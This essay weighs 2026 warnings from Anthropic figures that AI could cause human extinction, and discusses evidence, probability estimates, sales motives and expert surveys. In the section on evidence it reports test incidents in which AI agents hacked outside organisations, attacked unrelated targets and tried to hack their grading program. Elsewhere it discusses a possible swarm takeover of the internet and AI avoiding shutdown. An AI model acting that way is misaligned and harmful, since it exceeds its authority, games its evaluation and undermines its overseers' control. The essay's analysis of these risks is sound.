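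Evan Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

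Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and many people asked whether the warnings were part of the campaign to sell shares.

### The evidence behind the warnings

Coxon mainly offered testimony. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives soften this in the press but express fear in private. He was well placed to know what his colleagues believed. But the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) pointed out in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

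Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that the researcher called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said it was inadequate because each company carries on in the belief that, if it stopped, a competitor would move faster.

Hubinger gave no calculation for his number. He did say that today's models pose little risk, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

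Amodei pointed to incidents during AI testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Amodei wrote that in OpenAI's case a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also wrote that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI had sped up progress since the summer.

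| | What he warned of | Evidence | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Colleagues' private fears and the speed of progress | Perhaps a temporary ban on improving models |
| Hubinger | A more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | His own judgement | His post proposed nothing |
| Amodei | AI agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | The hacking incidents and AI's role in building AI | Slower progress, with outside evaluators inside each company |

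Amodei had the best evidence, but his claim was the least extreme. The incidents show that AI agents sometimes attack computers nobody told them to attack. However, ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that people had disabled some of the models' guardrails beforehand, which makes the incidents weaker evidence than they sound. They also provide little evidence about extinction. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) makes the general point that evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack cannot by itself establish how likely AI is to wipe out humanity.

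According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon thought the danger might require a temporary ban on improving models, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### What "more than 10%" means

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain has records of thousands of similar days, and anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Hubinger has no similar cases to draw on, so his number expresses how confident he is and can't be checked in this way.

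Even surviving the full ten years would barely test Hubinger's estimate. Suppose a reader thinks the true chance of extinction is equally likely to be 10%, as Hubinger says, or 0.1%, as a sceptic might. If humanity survives the decade, the probability that the sceptic was right rises only from 50% to 53% (0.999 / (0.999 + 0.9)).

Breaking the number into steps would make it easier to dispute. Someone might reach 10% by assigning a 50% chance to superintelligence within ten years, 50% to people then losing control of it, and 40% to it then killing everyone (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). Marcus objects mostly to the last step. He expects superintelligence eventually, but has never seen a sophisticated account of how it would wipe out the whole species. If he put the last step at 1% and accepted the others, he would get 0.25%. These figures are invented, but real ones would let readers see that the two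 men disagree far more about what a superintelligence would do than about whether it is coming.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that the warnings do not define the hazard. His title quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, and Benthall asks which outcomes count as similarly bad. The question matters because extinction and permanent subjection to machines could have very different probabilities.

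In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea of a fixed probability of extinction. He compared it to believing that the world is rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", when the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good reason to give two probabilities, one for carrying on as now and one for slowing down, because the cost-loss rule uses the difference between them. He gave neither. Amodei also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so delay would lead to deaths too. Suppose a year's delay led to 10 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone could therefore support slowing down even if they thought Hubinger's estimate was ten times too high, or accept the estimate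 and still oppose slowing down because they thought a year's delay wouldn't reduce the risk.

The press had less need to exaggerate than with GPT-2 because the original statement was already extreme, but the changes it made, though small, were not trivial. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to 10% and presented it as the risk without proper safeguards, a condition that was not in Hubinger's post. Davila Montenegro worried more about Coxon's "could", because people who repeat a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 easily turn it into a prediction that it will.

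### Do the warnings sell AI?

The communication scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI companies have to justify enormous investments, and that nothing makes their technology sound more powerful than the claim that it could end the human race. In his account, the claim also implies that AI can handle everyday tasks such as work emails. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a similar case. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, calls the practice "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises the power of a technology.

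In October the blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that such stories are "clearly false". He pointed out that in 2013, before working in the technology industry, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Pacing the frontier is recognisably the same idea, so Amodei did not invent it for a share sale.

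Alexander also argued that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI, both warn of catastrophe. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak about the danger. His resignation is better evidence of sincerity than if he had never worked there. The third winner of that award, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so people with a financial interest in AI can also be the ones offering reassurance.

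Some former employees risked or gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. According to paddo, Coxon left before he had earned the right to any of his Anthropic shares, so he gave up what he would have received by staying.

This is strong evidence that many of the people giving these warnings believe them. It does not refute Serazio, who grants that the danger may be real and says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. People who think AI will be immensely powerful are also more likely both to fear it and to start companies that build it.

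Whether the warnings bring in money is less clear. Marcus writes that investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone says AI will kill us all. But as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, investors had other reasons to be interested in Anthropic, which had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. The warnings also carried a commercial risk. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, which could stop both companies from training the models that investors were paying for.

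Coxon describes his bosses as expressing fear in private and toning it down for the press. This fits badly with the simplest version of the marketing theory, because executives would have no reason to tone down their fear in public if it sold products. They may, however, believe that moderate alarm sells better than the full extent of their fear.

The companies' actions are better evidence of whether they believe their warnings than their written statements are. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A long pause would be a large enough sacrifice to suggest that OpenAI believes its warnings, but a pause of a few days would not. A company that did not believe its own warnings could have done everything Anthropic had done by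 mid-September. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which is useful but a far smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and Amodei made slowing down conditional on coordination with other companies and governments. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

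### Do they distract from present harms?

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for the industry than talk of data centres, surveillance or war. She said militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Jones thinks the public may suspect the companies of using extinction warnings to hide copyright theft, bias and environmental damage.

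The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

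The experiments came before Coxon's posts, and reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure than several weeks of television coverage. More importantly, the experiments measured what individuals worry about, while Shoker was complaining about what the industry, journalists and politicians talk about. A senator who spends an hour on extinction cannot spend that hour on military AI, even if voters remain worried about both. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make the public forget present harms, but they don't show whether legislators neglect those harms.

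Hoes and Gilardi also did not compare a warning from an AI company with the same warning from an independent scientist, so it is still mostly a matter of opinion whether the public discounts a company's warning because of its commercial interest. Jones says people no longer know whether a new catastrophe is real or "an IPO lurks around the corner". He also cites a figure from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that 89% of the public favour regulating AI. If he is right on both points, distrust of the companies has not stopped people from wanting rules, and may even be one reason they want them.

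### Would the rules favour the companies that ask for them?

Alexander considers this the most popular of the cynical stories. If the public decides that AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, governments may leave it to a few large ones. Even modest rules can have this effect. If a team of embedded evaluators cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion but 10% at one earning $100 million.

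Amodei's essay gives critics a reason to suspect a commercial motive. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic had the most advantage to protect. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. But someone who sincerely feared a race would propose the same thing, because a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Since we would expect this proposal from either motive, we cannot infer Amodei's motive from it.

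The timing doesn't settle the question either. Amodei says that pausing made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and that the events of the summer changed his mind. The share sale and the hacking incidents came within months of each other, so an essay in September fits both explanations.

Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that the industry should not police itself. Setting motive aside in this way seems the most useful response to the charge, because if outsiders decide which companies the rules cover and who employs the evaluators, the rules can be good even if a company proposed them for bad reasons. The companies were unlikely to face binding federal rules in any case, since President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" intended to help China.

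### What other researchers think

Alexander's main evidence about independent experts is a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, which asked 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. He also reports that 72% wanted to give AI safety research a higher priority.

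These researchers were not agreeing with Hubinger, because the question included outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, and it was not about the next ten years. AI Impacts gives respondents slightly different versions of the question, one of which covers the next hundred years. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century is only about a 1% chance in any decade. Few people expect the risk to be spread evenly, but the survey does not measure how much of it respondents expect before 2036.

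The wording of the question also affected the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that in 2023 the median answer was 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one. If the 2024 figure covers all versions, the median at least doubled for most of them within a year. If it covers only the version whose median was already 10%, opinion may not have changed.

Most researchers invited to take surveys on AI risk do not respond. In 2023 AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. At least half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or more, but they make up only about 7.5% of everyone contacted, so in principle the people who did not respond could think very differently. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, described ignoring her invitation. She suspected that such surveys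 attract junior researchers with less email to answer and people keen to be heard.

AI Impacts has a good reply to the worry that enthusiasts for AI safety produced this result. Its invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5%, which supports Alexander's claim that the concern is not confined to companies. But a forecast from someone who has hardly thought about the question is not worth much. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates, and says they matter mainly because they disprove the idea that nobody in the field is worried.

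Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find some of the same things useful, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas.

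Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts would help. It might, but worried people also have more reason to read about the concepts, so worry could lead to familiarity. Marcus knows the arguments, having reviewed a book-length version, and was not convinced.

Researchers can answer a survey question about policy without estimating a probability. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Some of them may have been thinking about jobs or cyberattacks, so the result does not show that most of them agree with Hubinger's estimate.

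### Plain words or moderate ones

People who fear extinction disagree about how openly to say so. Nate Soares, co-author of the book Marcus reviewed, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that they should say what they believe without embarrassment. He wrote that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so anyone who treats this belief as shameful teaches others to see it that way. He supported this with anecdotes rather than experiments.

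Coxon's resignation looks like a success for this approach. According to paddo, his first post had 169 million views by 13 September, whereas Jan Leike's milder resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6 million. However, paddo thinks the message spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it. If so, support from colleagues mattered more than blunt wording. The number of views also doesn't measure agreement, since some people viewed the post to laugh at it.

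Moderates fear ridicule, and the warnings did attract it. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and accused him of "huffing the fumes". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. But toning down the message offers only limited protection. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was "not sure" about GPT-2, and people still mocked the company for years.

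Failed predictions may do more lasting damage. Serazio observes that the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause used much the same language as Coxon, and Jones lists technology leaders' forecasts that did not come true. Several of Jones's examples, such as the end of spam and a man on Mars, were promises, not warnings. Those examples are reasons to distrust executives' predictions in general, but they are not evidence that executives exaggerate danger.

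Reviews of past AI forecasts give different impressions of their accuracy. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months most forecasters had expected AI to improve too slowly, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. The two partly agree, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. Both mostly graded predictions about what AI would be able to do, so they don't show whether people who predict disaster tend to be right.

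The studies of false alarms in weather forecasting suggest that the AI companies would lose some but not all of their credibility if a date they predicted passed without the event. The experiment on sea level rise also gives a reason to be careful with blunt wording, since adding only the worst case to a prediction did not make people trust scientists more. None of this research tested warnings about a hazard that could happen only once, or warnings from people who had shares to sell.

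Part of the dispute comes from confusing frankness with certainty. Hubinger was as blunt as Soares could want, but he also said that today's models pose little risk and that his figure was a personal estimate. Marcus and Jones mostly object to the lack of a mechanism and the round numbers, and softer wording would not supply a mechanism or a better number.

Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet has the earliest deadline, between March and September 2027. Todd found that developments company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months, so even the earlier date could slip to March 2028. Amodei wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, so a year without one would not prove him wrong, though many people will probably say it did.
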